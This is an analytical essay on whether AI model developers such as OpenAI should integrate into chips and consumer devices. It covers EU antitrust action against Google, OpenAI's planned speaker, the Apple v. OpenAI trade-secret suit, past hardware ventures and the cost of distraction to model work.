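Fines have probably been a weak deterrent. On 2 July 2026 the EU's highest court confirmed a €4.125 billion fine on Google over its past Android practices (PPC Land, 2026). The original decision dates from 2018 (Law360, *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine*). The fine is worth about $4.7 billion, less than a quarter of what Google pays Apple for search in a year. Three weeks after the ruling, the European Commission fined Google another €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for restricting how apps on Google Play could direct customers to cheaper offers (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026).

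Orders to open an operating system can weaken the business case for integration. If Google has to give ChatGPT the same access to Android as Gemini, free of charge, owning Android still brings Google data, revenue and a say in the design, but much less power to exclude competitors. The same order makes a phone of its own less valuable to OpenAI as insurance against being shut out, at least in Europe, because a regulator now requires Google to provide some of the access that the phone was supposed to secure. That protection is incomplete because Google's appeal could succeed, the deadlines run to 2028, and Scott Morton expects that the Commission will have to issue further orders and enforce them.

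A newcomer can integrate with little legal risk while its device has only a million users, because it is too small to shut out competitors, but the risk would grow if the device succeeded. The Digital Markets Act covers virtual assistants as well as operating systems. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets several tests, one of which is that a service has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025. If the Commission designated ChatGPT, OpenAI might have to give outside companies the same access to its users as its own services have, and a device that ran only ChatGPT would make that duty harder to meet.

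## Making and selling a consumer device

A developer that sells its own device doesn't need Apple's or Google's permission to reach the people who buy it. OpenAI plans to start with a speaker in 2027. But training a good model teaches a company very little about making speakers, and inventors in other industries have often lost out to companies that were better at manufacturing and selling.

### Who profits from an invention

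The economist David Teece gave the standard explanation in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986). One of his examples was EMI, the British electronics company that introduced the CT scanner to the United States in 1973. EMI had lost its lead by 1979 and left the business by 1981. The scanner was so complicated that hospitals needed training, servicing and quick repairs, and General Electric already had the sales force and engineers to provide them.

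Teece argued that who profits from an invention depends on how easily others can copy it, whether the industry has settled on a standard design, and who holds the complementary assets, meaning the manufacturing, distribution, brand and service that turn an invention into sales. If copying is easy and products are similar, the profit goes to whoever owns the scarce complementary assets. RC Cola sold the first cola in a can and the first diet cola, but Coca-Cola and Pepsi copied both and already had the distribution.

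Some of these assets are generic. A factory that makes running shoes can make them for any brand, so an inventor can safely hire it. Others are specialised. Mazda's rotary engine needed repair shops that had learned a design no other car maker was selling. Relying on an outside owner for a specialised asset exposes the inventor to hold-up.

Teece advised an inventor to build or buy an asset only if it is specialised and critical, the inventor can afford it, and competitors are not already better placed. Otherwise, the inventor should contract with a company that has the asset.

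Copying is fairly easy in AI, where competitors soon match a leading model. Apple, Google and Amazon already make and sell devices in enormous numbers, so Teece's advice seems to favour a contract with a device maker. OpenAI had one with Apple for Siri, but Apple then turned to Gemini for its next models. An owner of complementary assets can easily replace its partner when several models are good enough. OpenAI has one advantage that EMI lacked, since ChatGPT's brand and many users are also complementary assets.

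### What a model developer lacks

A device needs at least six things that a model developer doesn't normally have.

| Asset | How a developer can get it | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial design | Buy a studio or hire designers | Experienced people are few, and their former employers may sue |
| Component supply | Buy from the companies that supply phone makers | Larger customers often come first |
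| Manufacturing quality | Hire a contract manufacturer | The developer's own engineers must still find the faults |
| Retail | Sell online, or borrow space in other companies' shops | Shops take a share, and people want to try on anything they wear |
| Repair and returns | Hire service companies | A poor first version makes this very expensive |
| App ecosystem | Borrow one, by using Android or connecting to web services | Programmers write for devices that already have many users |

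A company with enough money can solve most of the first five problems. Apple hires other companies to assemble its phones, and press reports have named two of them, Luxshare and Foxconn, as manufacturers for OpenAI. But contract manufacturers follow the customer's design and tests, including any mistakes in them. If 3% of five million speakers fail in the first year and each replacement costs $200, the company loses $30 million, and the early reviews will be bad.

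An app ecosystem is the hardest part of a consumer device business to acquire because users and programmers each wait for the other. A home speaker needs far fewer apps than a phone, which is one good reason to start with a speaker. The speaker could also use the services that already run inside ChatGPT.

### What a device adds to a phone app

Supporters of a dedicated device expect it to sense more of the user's surroundings, suit voice and agents better than a phone does, bring in hardware revenue, and collect useful data. Nearly every buyer will already own a phone that can run the developer's app, so the device has to improve on a phone with the app.

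The argument that a dedicated device gives an AI more context is strongest in a room where the phone is out of reach. A speaker with a camera can notice a pan boiling over while the cook's hands are covered in flour. But a phone has a camera, a microphone and location data, and its owner carries it outside the home. A speaker also gets no special access to the phone, so, like ChatGPT, it couldn't read a text message from the dentist.

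A developer that makes its own voice device can give its assistant a wake word and have it start immediately, abilities that Apple and Google have largely reserved for their own assistants. The device can also notify the user when an agent finishes a long job. But voice is a poor way to compare ten flights or check a payment, so people using a speaker without a screen will often have to go back to their phones. A speaker in a shared kitchen also has to identify who is talking before it reads anyone's email aloud.

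A device may earn a developer little unless it brings in new subscribers. Suppose a speaker sells for $300, a shop keeps $45, parts, assembly and shipping cost $165, and returns cost $10. That leaves $80. If the speaker's replies use $2 of computing a month, three years of use costs $72, so the developer makes only $8 on a buyer who already pays for ChatGPT or never will. If a buyer takes out a $20 monthly subscription because of the speaker and costs $4 a month to serve in total, the developer makes $656 over three years, including the $80 from the sale.

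OpenAI paid about $6.5 billion for the hardware company that is making its device. If one buyer in five is a new subscriber, the average buyer brings in about $138, and OpenAI would have to sell 47 million speakers to recover that price. If only one in twenty is, it would have to sell about 161 million. This calculation assigns the whole price to the speaker, although the team OpenAI bought will make several products, and it leaves out what OpenAI has spent on development since. The business case therefore depends on subscriptions, which people can already buy on OpenAI's website.

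The device would collect a small amount of new kinds of data, such as long conversations in noisy rooms, which could improve voice models. Ten million speaker owners would equal less than 1% of the number of people who use ChatGPT every week. Recordings from homes also carry legal risk, because they pick up children and guests. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle US charges that it had kept children's Alexa recordings for too long.

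Hands-free use at home is the only one of the four benefits that a phone app clearly can't match today. Regulators may narrow even that advantage, since Google has to open Android's wake word to other assistants in Europe.

### OpenAI's plans

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would buy io, a start-up founded by Jony Ive, Apple's former head of design, and several former colleagues. The price was about $6.5 billion in shares, including a stake OpenAI already held. The deal closed that July and brought in about 55 people, at well over $100 million each. Ive did not become an employee. His design firm, LoveFrom, stayed independent and took on design work for OpenAI, so in Teece's terms OpenAI integrated the engineering but contracted for the design.

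OpenAI has said little about the product. Chris Lehane, its policy chief, said in January 2026 that the company was on track to unveil a first device in the second half of the year, but did not promise to sell it by then, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI计划2026年下半年发布首款硬件产品* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Axios. In February, during a trademark dispute over the name "io", OpenAI told the court that the device would not reach customers before the end of February 2027. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in a July interview that a "family of devices" was "coming soon", but gave no date (Gangwar, *Not just one*, 2026). By early December OpenAI had not shown the speaker.

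OpenAI has shipped one piece of hardware, a small keypad for programmers called the Codex Micro, which it made with the keyboard company Work Louder. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*, rightly treats the keypad as a separate category. A keypad for people who already use OpenAI's coding tool needs little retail distribution and no app ecosystem.

Everything else comes from press reports that rely on unnamed people.

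- In February 2026 The Information reported a speaker with a camera, due in early 2027, as well as a smart lamp and possibly glasses, according to MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026).
- In July Bloomberg described a portable speaker with no screen, a rechargeable battery, a camera and mechanical parts that move by themselves. OpenAI wants it to feel like a physical ChatGPT, as Moon (2026), in *OpenAI's first device will reportedly be a 'humanlike' rechargeable speaker*, put it. Constantin adds that people inside the company call it a computer, and that it would control appliances, answer messages and learn about its owner from sources such as email.
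- In August Bloomberg reported a doughnut shape and a price above $300, details that TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026) relayed.
- In December Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported a launch in 2027 and a size close to that of an ice-hockey puck. The device would run ChatGPT Dots, which gives a personality to the feature that lets ChatGPT operate a computer. With permission, Dots can read email and calendars and even shop with the user's money, according to IT之家's *OpenAI首款AI硬件曝光* (2026).

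These reports agree, but most of them trace back to Bloomberg, so their agreement confirms less than it seems to. The launch date is firmer, since The Information's report and OpenAI's court filing both point to 2027. In a recording of a staff meeting that the Wall Street Journal obtained in May 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked of shipping 100 million devices. That many devices would cover the purchase price under the more generous assumption above, but not under the other.

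### Apple v. OpenAI

On 10 July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, io Products and two former Apple employees in a federal court in California, accusing them of a coordinated scheme to take confidential information and speed up OpenAI's move into consumer hardware (Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*). One of the two, Tang Tan, worked at Apple for 24 years and led product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch before he helped found io. He is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. The other, Chang Liu, is a former iPhone engineer who joined OpenAI in January 2026.

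According to *A trial date is set in Apple and OpenAI's ongoing legal battle* (Sellers, 2026), Apple alleges that Tan and Liu directed Apple employees who were interviewing at OpenAI to describe unreleased devices, components, manufacturing processes and relationships with suppliers. Apple also claims that OpenAI's leaders told candidates to bring prototypes to "show and tell" sessions, and that Liu used a flaw in Apple's login system to download files after leaving. These are close to what Teece means by complementary assets, so if the claims are true, OpenAI was taking assets that he would have advised it to buy or borrow.

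OpenAI and both men deny the allegations. OpenAI argues that Apple has named only broad categories of information and has presented ordinary job interviews as theft. It also blames Apple for encouraging staff to use personal iCloud accounts for work, and says Apple employees kept sending Liu technical questions after he had left. Apple replies that the iCloud material has nothing to do with its main allegation about the downloaded files. *Apple, OpenAI Head to Court in High-Stakes AI Trade Secret Fight* (Claims Journal, 2026) sets out both positions.

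California generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, so Apple can't keep its engineers from leaving. They may use their general skills anywhere but may not take trade secrets with them. Knowing how to test a hinge could be a general skill or a trade secret, depending on how specific the knowledge is and whether Apple protected it, so the dispute is hard for outsiders to judge.

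At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant a preliminary injunction, which would stop OpenAI from using the disputed information before the trial. But he called Apple's request to inspect every device that held its secrets a "huge ask" (Claims Journal, *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker*, 2026). The same day, OpenAI voluntarily agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues (Mendes, *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*, 2026). It also agreed to collect forensic copies of 14 employees' devices (Levytam, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*, 2026).

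Neither that undertaking nor a judge's view of a preliminary injunction establishes that OpenAI did anything wrong. The undertaking will have little effect on OpenAI if its designs really are independent, but if they aren't, engineers may have to redo work a few months before the planned launch. Later in October, Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over more information about its recruitment and its employees' use of devices and tools (AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026)).

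Hours before the hearing, OpenAI said that an employee who had come from Apple and later returned there had sent more than a hundred confidential files about unreleased OpenAI hardware to personal accounts and presented OpenAI's plans to senior Apple executives. Apple said it had found no evidence for this. On 27 November OpenAI filed counterclaims accusing Apple of stealing OpenAI's trade secrets and discouraging suppliers from working on OpenAI's devices, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Countersues Apple For Stealing Trade Secrets* (2026). OpenAI called Apple's employment practices a trap that lets Apple accuse almost anyone who leaves, and said that 400 people had moved from Apple to OpenAI (Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026)).

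Apple called the counterclaims an attempt to distract from its case. It also said that OpenAI had already "been ordered" to stop using Apple's confidential information, whereas Mendes described a voluntary promise.

The accusation about suppliers matters most for other developers. *OpenAI Countersues Apple* (Tsai, 2026) gathers coverage of OpenAI's claim that Apple responded to its plans by "unlawfully pressuring vendors." No court has tested the claim. If it is true, component supply is less open to newcomers than it looks, because a factory that earns most of its income from Apple may turn down a small order from Apple's competitor.

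The trial is due to start on 19 July 2027, so OpenAI could have its speaker on sale before a jury decides whether the design contains Apple's secrets. A verdict against OpenAI would then affect finished stock as well as plans.

### When a distributor becomes a competitor

OpenAI was already Apple's partner when OpenAI bought io, and it still depends on the iPhone to reach many of its users. A developer that starts making devices gives any device maker that distributes its models a reason to favour another model, withhold features or stop sharing plans.

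Suppose 300 million people use ChatGPT mainly on iPhones and each brings OpenAI $10 a year after costs. If worse treatment by Apple drove away a tenth of them, OpenAI would lose $300 million a year. If each speaker brought in $138 over three years, or $46 a year, OpenAI would need about 6.5 million speakers in use to replace that income. These figures are invented, but the imbalance is realistic because the new device starts with no users while the distributor has hundreds of millions.

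It is unclear whether buying io hurt OpenAI's position with Apple. Apple and Google announced the Gemini deal eight months after OpenAI announced the purchase, but neither company has said that io played a part. Apple had other reasons to prefer Google, including the quality of Gemini and a long commercial relationship over search. ChatGPT was also still available in the Siri AI app that Apple introduced in June 2026, a month before it sued.

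In other industries, customers have sometimes left a supplier that competed with them, depending on how easily they could replace it. Samsung made the processors for Apple's early iPhones while its own Galaxy phones were becoming their main competitor. Apple sued Samsung over the design of those phones in 2011, and in 2014 began moving its processors to TSMC, which sells no phones. Samsung lost that business but continued to supply Apple with screens and memory, which were harder to replace. When Microsoft launched its Surface computers in 2012, the chairman of the PC maker Acer publicly urged it to reconsider. Acer and other PC makers kept selling Windows computers because they had no good alternative.

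Google has managed the conflict best. It makes Pixel phones, yet Samsung puts Gemini on its handsets and Apple is building on Gemini. Pixel is too small to worry either company much, and Samsung would struggle to replace Android, as Apple would Google's search payments. OpenAI has less to offer Apple, because several other developers could replace it in Siri.

The danger is smaller for a developer whose distributor has already turned to a competitor, since it has less left to lose.

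### Five earlier devices

Technology companies have tried many times to enter consumer hardware, though few of those attempts resemble a model developer's. Of the five below, two clearly failed and three led to products that lasted.

| Device | Launch | Starting price | Sales | Reported losses or costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humane AI Pin | April 2024 | $699, plus $24 a month | About 10,000 | Investors put in more than $230 million; HP paid $116 million for most of the assets |
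| Amazon Fire Phone | July 2014 | $199 with a two-year phone contract | Amazon published no total | $170 million charge, mostly for unsold phones and supplier commitments |
| Amazon Echo | November 2014 | $199 | About 600 million Alexa devices by 2025 | More than $25 billion across Amazon's devices, 2017–2021 |
| Google Pixel | October 2016 | $649 | About 10 million in 2023 | Google does not publish them |
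| Meta's Ray-Ban glasses | September 2021 | $299 | More than 7 million smart glasses in 2025 | $19.2 billion in 2025 for Meta's whole hardware and virtual-reality division |

Former Apple employees founded Humane, so it had design experience. Its AI Pin clipped to clothing, answered questions by voice and projected text onto the wearer's palm. Reviewers found it slow and often wrong, and it overheated. It was meant to do a phone's work but did most of it worse, and owners paid a monthly fee for it on top of their phone bill. The Verge reported that, between May and August 2024, customers returned more pins than they bought. Humane shut down the service in February 2025, ten months after launch.

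Amazon is one of the world's largest retailers, but its retail strength could not make up for the apps the Fire Phone lacked. The phone ran Amazon's own version of Android, without Google's apps, and Amazon's store offered about 240,000 apps when Google's had more than a million. Within two months of launch, Amazon had cut the phone's price with a contract to 99 cents.

Amazon launched the Echo four months after the Fire Phone, sold it through the same store and was just as willing to lose money on it. The Echo played music, set timers and answered simple questions across a room. It didn't need many apps, and buyers could keep their existing phones. This is the most informative comparison of the group because so much about the company stayed the same. But the Echo also shows that a product can last without earning a profit. Amazon sold it cheaply in the hope that owners would shop by voice,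 and mostly they didn't. The $25 billion loss that The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 covers the whole devices business, including Kindles, so the Echo's share is uncertain.

Google bought Motorola for $12.5 billion in 2012 and sold the phone business to Lenovo two years later for $2.9 billion, though it kept most of the patents. It tried again in 2017, agreeing to pay $1.1 billion for part of HTC's phone engineering team. Google's Pixel phones still have about 1% of the world market. Google also uses them to show what Android and Gemini can do, which justifies a small business that sales alone might not.

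For its smart glasses, Meta got its complementary assets from EssilorLuxottica, the owner of Ray-Ban, which supplied a brand that people already wore, the lenses and about 18,000 shops where customers could try the glasses on. The first version still did badly. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had sold about 300,000 pairs by early 2023 and that only about one owner in ten used them each month. The second version, released in October 2023, had a better camera and better sound, and soon gained an AI assistant. Sales rose into the millions. The partnership was not enough to make the first version succeed, but it let Meta try again without building shops. In 2025 Meta bought a stake of nearly 3% in EssilorLuxottica, which gives it some protection if EssilorLuxottica considers working with another technology company.

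The products that survived were useful even without their AI. The Echo was a decent speaker, the glasses were ordinary sunglasses with a camera, and Pixel ran every Android app. The companies behind them could also afford years of losses, while Humane had to succeed quickly. These two explanations are hard to separate with only five cases, particularly since the best-funded company here also made the Fire Phone, which failed. The selection is also uneven, because reporters tend to cover famous failures and successes rather than dull products. None of the five came from a company whose main business was selling its own AI models.

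OpenAI's reported speaker resembles the Echo more than the pin because it would stay at home and not try to replace the phone. But an Echo that plays music and sets timers costs far less than $300, so buyers would be paying the difference for an agent that reliably handles their email and shopping. The speaker would also compete with Apple's HomeView, a $299 smart display that runs Siri AI and had been introduced by mid-October 2026, according to iClarified. The HomeView has a screen, and Apple already has shops to sell it and engineers to repair it.

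## Distraction from model work: attention, talent and computing power

Amazon could lose money on its devices for years, and the losses appeared in its accounts. A model developer that starts making speakers or chips may also improve its models more slowly, which won't appear in its accounts. People usually call this distraction, a word that covers four separate problems that don't always occur together.

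### Four costs

Senior managers have limited time, and the economist Edith Penrose explained in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) why money doesn't quickly buy more of it. Expansion needs people who know the company and have worked together, and newcomers gain that experience only by working with the managers already there. If a developer has 50 experienced managers who can each spare a fifth of their time, and each newcomer takes up a quarter of a colleague's time in the first year, the company can absorb at most 40 newcomers a year, and fewer if its managers are also negotiating with foundries. Penrose thought this limited how fast a firm could grow, not how large it could become, because the managers who set up a new business are free again once it runs smoothly.

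A new business can also take staff from model work. This hurts that work when the business takes the few people both need, such as engineers who make a model run quickly on a chip or researchers who know what the next model will look like. Moving an expert on speaker factories has no such effect.

Computing power is easier to count than attention or talent. Every accelerator hour that serves a new product is an hour that researchers can't use for experiments, at least during a shortage.

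Finally, an in-house supplier is under less pressure to perform than an outside one. Oliver Williamson argued in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) that an outside supplier keeps the money it saves and can lose the customer, whereas an in-house division gets a budget and expects its failures to be forgiven. Managers also favour projects run by their colleagues. Intel's processor designers depended on Intel's own factories, whose new manufacturing process arrived years late. AMD had given up its factories in 2009, so by 2019 it could sell processors made on TSMC's newer process while Intel still made most of its processors on its old one.

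In the base case, a custom chip that did 35% of a merchant chip's work would cost about $4,300 more than the merchant chip it replaced. A developer that used such chips in place of 100,000 merchant chips would waste about $430 million on top of the design cost. But firms can cancel in-house chips that fall short, as Meta did with its early inference chip.

### When distraction outweighs the gain

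The argument for staying out of a new business has four premises:

1. Experienced managers, leading researchers and computing power are scarce inside the developer.
2. The developer can't buy more of them quickly.
3. The new business draws on the same people and machines as the models.
4. The model progress it loses is worth more than the new business brings in.

Accelerators are still in short supply, and Penrose's limit applies to any company growing this fast. Leading staff are scarce enough that competitors keep hiring them away. 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), a Chinese news report, counts at least 11 senior departures from OpenAI between April and mid-July 2026. Three of them had run its Stargate computing project and went to Meta. The first two premises therefore hold for any leading developer, but the other two depend on what the developer wants to make.

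| Cost | Custom chip | Consumer device |
|---|---|---|
| Managers' time | Contracts with a design partner, a foundry and memory makers | Suppliers, shops, repairs and lawsuits, for as long as the device is on sale |
| Staff who could work on models | Performance engineers and model architects | Voice researchers and product managers |
| Computing power | The design tools use some, but the finished chips add much more | Every device in use takes some, for years |
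| Discipline | Weak, because the developer is the main customer | Stronger, because shoppers can refuse to buy |

The advantage of co-design comes from conversations between chip designers and model researchers, so developing a chip takes up the time of a company's most valuable staff. A device mostly doesn't need those researchers. OpenAI says 400 people have moved to it from Apple, and few of them would otherwise have been training language models. But a device uses computing power without adding any. At the $2 a month assumed earlier for a speaker's replies, ten million speakers would use $240 million of computing a year.

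For the fourth premise, suppose that releasing a model a month late costs its developer 5% of a quarter's revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of almost $17 billion, that is about $850 million. In the base case, a custom chip that replaces 200,000 merchant chips saves $1.5 billion after the cost of the design, so it is worthwhile unless it delays the models by nearly two months. Five million speakers that each bring in $138 would earn $690 million before development costs, which a 25-day delay would cancel. The 5% is a guess, and nobody outside these companies knows how long such projects delay a model, if they do at all. Still, the comparison suggests that a much shorter delay would cancel the gain from a device than from a chip bought in large numbers.

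### OpenAI's "code red"

On 1 December 2025, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was in a "code red" over ChatGPT. His memo called for a "surge" to improve the product, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI’s ‘code red’ forces slowdown in health AI agents*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI would move staff and attention to ChatGPT's personalisation, speed and reliability, and to the range of questions it could answer. MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025) also lists image generation.

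To free people for this, OpenAI put off its advertising plans, its health and shopping agents and Pulse, a personal assistant, as Associated Press (2025) also reported. Gizmodo mentions temporary transfers between teams, which is fairly direct evidence for the third premise. Altman evidently thought that the people working on these products could improve ChatGPT instead. The reported lists of delayed work did not include the chip or the consumer device. The design of the chip, Jalapeño, had gone to manufacture in November, and its circuit engineers could have done little for ChatGPT's personalisation.

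Ten days after the memo, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro. It scored 155.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI, a research group, compiles from many benchmarks. The previous record was 153.1, held by Gemini 3 Pro. The memo can't have caused the improvement, because OpenAI was already planning to release a new reasoning model the following week when the memo went out. The two scores' margins of error also overlap. The code red shows what OpenAI's managers believed about distraction, but it is poor evidence on whether removing a distraction improves a model.

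### The cuts of 2026

In March 2026 Fidji Simo, who then ran OpenAI's products, told staff, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," according to *OpenAI's Sora decision is all about AI compute* (2026). She wanted the company to concentrate on coding and business users. On 24 March OpenAI said it would close Sora, its video app, six months after launch. It also dropped plans to handle purchases inside ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). It kept testing advertisements and working on a device with Jony Ive.

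Reports give several reasons for closing Sora. The app cost roughly $1 million a day, and its users had fallen from about a million to fewer than 500,000, according to ARY News' *OpenAI Sora shutdown driven by massive costs and declining usage* (2026). Tangermann, also drawing on the Wall Street Journal, argues in *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down* that the need for computing power for coding and business products mattered more than cost or copyright trouble. In Axios's view, legal risk before a stock-market listing also played a part.

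At the rent SpaceX first charged Anthropic, $1 million a day pays for about 7,900 GPUs, less than 4% of the number in Colossus 1. Closing the app alone would therefore have freed only a modest amount of computing power. OpenAI would free more if it also stopped training new video models, and the researchers who trained them may have been more valuable than the GPUs.

In April OpenAI broke up OpenAI for Science, which built research tools, and moved its work into the groups responsible for models, products and infrastructure (Quartz, 2026). The heads of that unit and of Sora left on the same day, along with the technical chief for business applications. The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* reports that departing staff have gone to Anthropic, Meta and start-ups. A developer can therefore lose some of the talent that refocusing was meant to free up.

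OpenAI ended its separate robotics team in the autumn, as Shao (2026) first reported in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*. The researchers joined the main research group, and the hardware staff joined the product organisation. OpenAI said its general models, including GPT-6 Astra, had proved able to control robots directly, so a separate model for robots no longer made sense. Shao also notes that the company was under pressure to control costs after a reported quarterly operating loss of $10.9 billion. OpenAI still plans to show a humanoid robot in 2027.

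OpenAI is still pursuing vertical integration despite these decisions. Altman told Time magazine in August that OpenAI was behind where it wanted to be in both its products and its research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Time report, says that OpenAI had also scaled back its browser, Atlas, to concentrate on its coding tool, Codex. But chips, data centres, personal devices and humanoid robots were all still in its plans. OpenAI may also reverse one of the cuts, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*.

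OpenAI may have kept the chip and the device because they use different people from the models, or because it had already paid so much for the device team, which would be an example of the weak discipline that Williamson described. Outsiders can't tell which. According to the Time report, OpenAI's products lagged because ChatGPT's rapid growth led the company to neglect programmers and businesses. The distraction in that account came from OpenAI's most successful model product, not from the chip or the device.

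### Developers that stayed narrow

Anthropic is the usual example of a focused developer. Axios credits it with concentrating closely on coding tools. Time put its annualised revenue above $65 billion in August, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company did not need code reds because it sold mainly to businesses. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company would work on foundation models and leave applications to others.

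Executives at companies with more layers argue the opposite. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, regularly credits its "full stack" for its progress in AI, and Sarah Friar makes a similar case for OpenAI. Executives tend to praise whatever strategy their company already follows, so none of these statements is strong evidence. The narrow companies' later actions are more informative. Anthropic now has a chip team, though of only fifteen people, and DeepSeek is also working on a chip. Both apparently decided that a small chip programme would harm their models less than depending on suppliers would.

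### Do integrated firms build better models?

If owning chips helped a developer's models a great deal, chip owners should rank near the top of Epoch's index. The table gives each developer's best score among models released by 2 August 2026.

| Developer | Best model | Score | Own accelerators in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | None |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | None yet |
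| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | None |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | Yes, since 2019 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | TPU, for training and inference |
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash | 154.4 | None |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | MTIA, mainly for ranking posts |
| SpaceX with xAI | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | None |

The order at the top of the index changed little in the autumn. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored a record 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the index and are roughly tied, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Google came much closer with Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 166 in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

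The same models lead other tests, but their order varies. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but finds it weak at software engineering.

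Anthropic and OpenAI therefore share the lead while running almost entirely on chips that other companies designed, which refutes the claim that a developer must design its own chips to lead. The opposite claim, that chip work ruins a developer's models, is equally hard to defend given Google's score of 166. A sample of eight companies is too small to show whether designing chips helps or hurts a little.

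In the August table, the three developers with their own accelerators average 155.1 and the other five average 158.0. Scores vary so much within each group that a gap this large would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time if chips made no difference. With so few companies, the effect would have to be about five or six points to stand out clearly, which is four or five months of progress at the recent pace of the best models.

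The companies also differ in too many other ways. Google funds its research with search advertising, while Anthropic raises money from investors. Meta's recommendation chip could hardly have improved the Muse models. Spending on computing doesn't clearly explain the order either, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *Welcome to December 6, 2026* (Wissner-Gross, 2026). Anthropic isn't a clear example of an unintegrated company, because it uses TPUs and Trainium chips, which exist only because Google and Amazon integrated.

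Following one company over time removes some of these differences. Google has used its own chips since 2015. Of the thirteen models that set a new record on the index from September 2024 to June 2026, ten were OpenAI's, two were Google's and one was Anthropic's. Google's best score rose by about 11 points between February and October 2026, more than the gap between the top and bottom of the August table. Its policy of making its own chips didn't change in that time, so something else, such as research ideas or the timing of a large training run, must account for most of the rise. A company's own chips may also make its models cheaper to run, but the index doesn't measure that.

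### Evidence from other industries

Older industries offer many more companies to compare. In *Vertical Integration and Input Flows* (2014), Enghin Atalay, Ali Hortaçsu and Chad Syverson used government records of what individual plants shipped and where to study American firms that own successive stages of production. About half of the upstream plants shipped nothing to their own firm's downstream plants, which would be surprising if firms integrated to secure their inputs.

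Atalay and colleagues suggested that the firms were sharing intangible things instead, such as management know-how. They found that plants that changed hands came to resemble their new owner's other plants. If so, a new stage can benefit from a company's managers without trading anything with the rest of the firm. Google's skill at running data centres could help its chip designers in this way. However, the people who have this know-how have limited time, so sharing it uses the same scarce resource that Penrose described. The records that Atalay and colleagues used also cover factories and warehouses, whereas a developer that designs a chip intends to use most of the output itself.

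Philip Berger and Eli Ofek (1995) compared the market value of diversified American companies with an estimate of what their divisions would be worth as separate firms. Between 1986 and 1991, the companies were worth 13–15% less than the sum of their parts, though the gap was smaller when the divisions were in related industries. Berger and Ofek attributed part of the gap to overinvestment and to strong divisions subsidising weak ones. OpenAI might similarly use ChatGPT's income to support a disappointing speaker.

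Belén Villalonga (2004) challenged the result. Companies choose how to report their divisions and often combine several businesses in one. When she used government data on individual business sites instead, diversified companies were worth more than comparable focused ones. In another study, she found that the discount largely disappeared once she compared diversified companies with similar companies that had stayed focused, which suggests that many had been worth less before they diversified.

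Given this dispute, it is unsafe to assume that breadth destroys value. Berger and Ofek's finding about related industries may still be useful, because a chip built for the developer's own models is closer to its existing work than a speaker is. But share prices measure what investors expect the whole company to earn, so a developer could gain in value while its models fell behind.

### Ways to limit the cost

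A developer can give the new business its own staff, budget and head. This protects the researchers' time, but it works better for a device business than for a chip business. Engineers building a smart speaker can use the model much as an outside customer would, while a chip team that rarely talks to the model researchers loses most of the benefit of designing chips and models together. Separation also makes it easier to judge the business on its own results and close it if they are poor.

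Outside partners can do much of the work. Broadcom supplies engineers for Jalapeño, and EssilorLuxottica supplied the shops for Meta's glasses. Using a partner frees up more staff time than management time, since someone senior still has to negotiate the contract and settle disputes. The developer can also restore some competitive pressure on its chip team by continuing to buy merchant chips and letting its engineers choose between those and its own. That works only if the head of the chip programme can't overrule the engineers.

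AI systems can also do some of the engineering, as OpenAI's agents did on Jalapeño. The robotics decision goes further because a general model took over work that used to need a separate model, so improving the main model also improves the side business.

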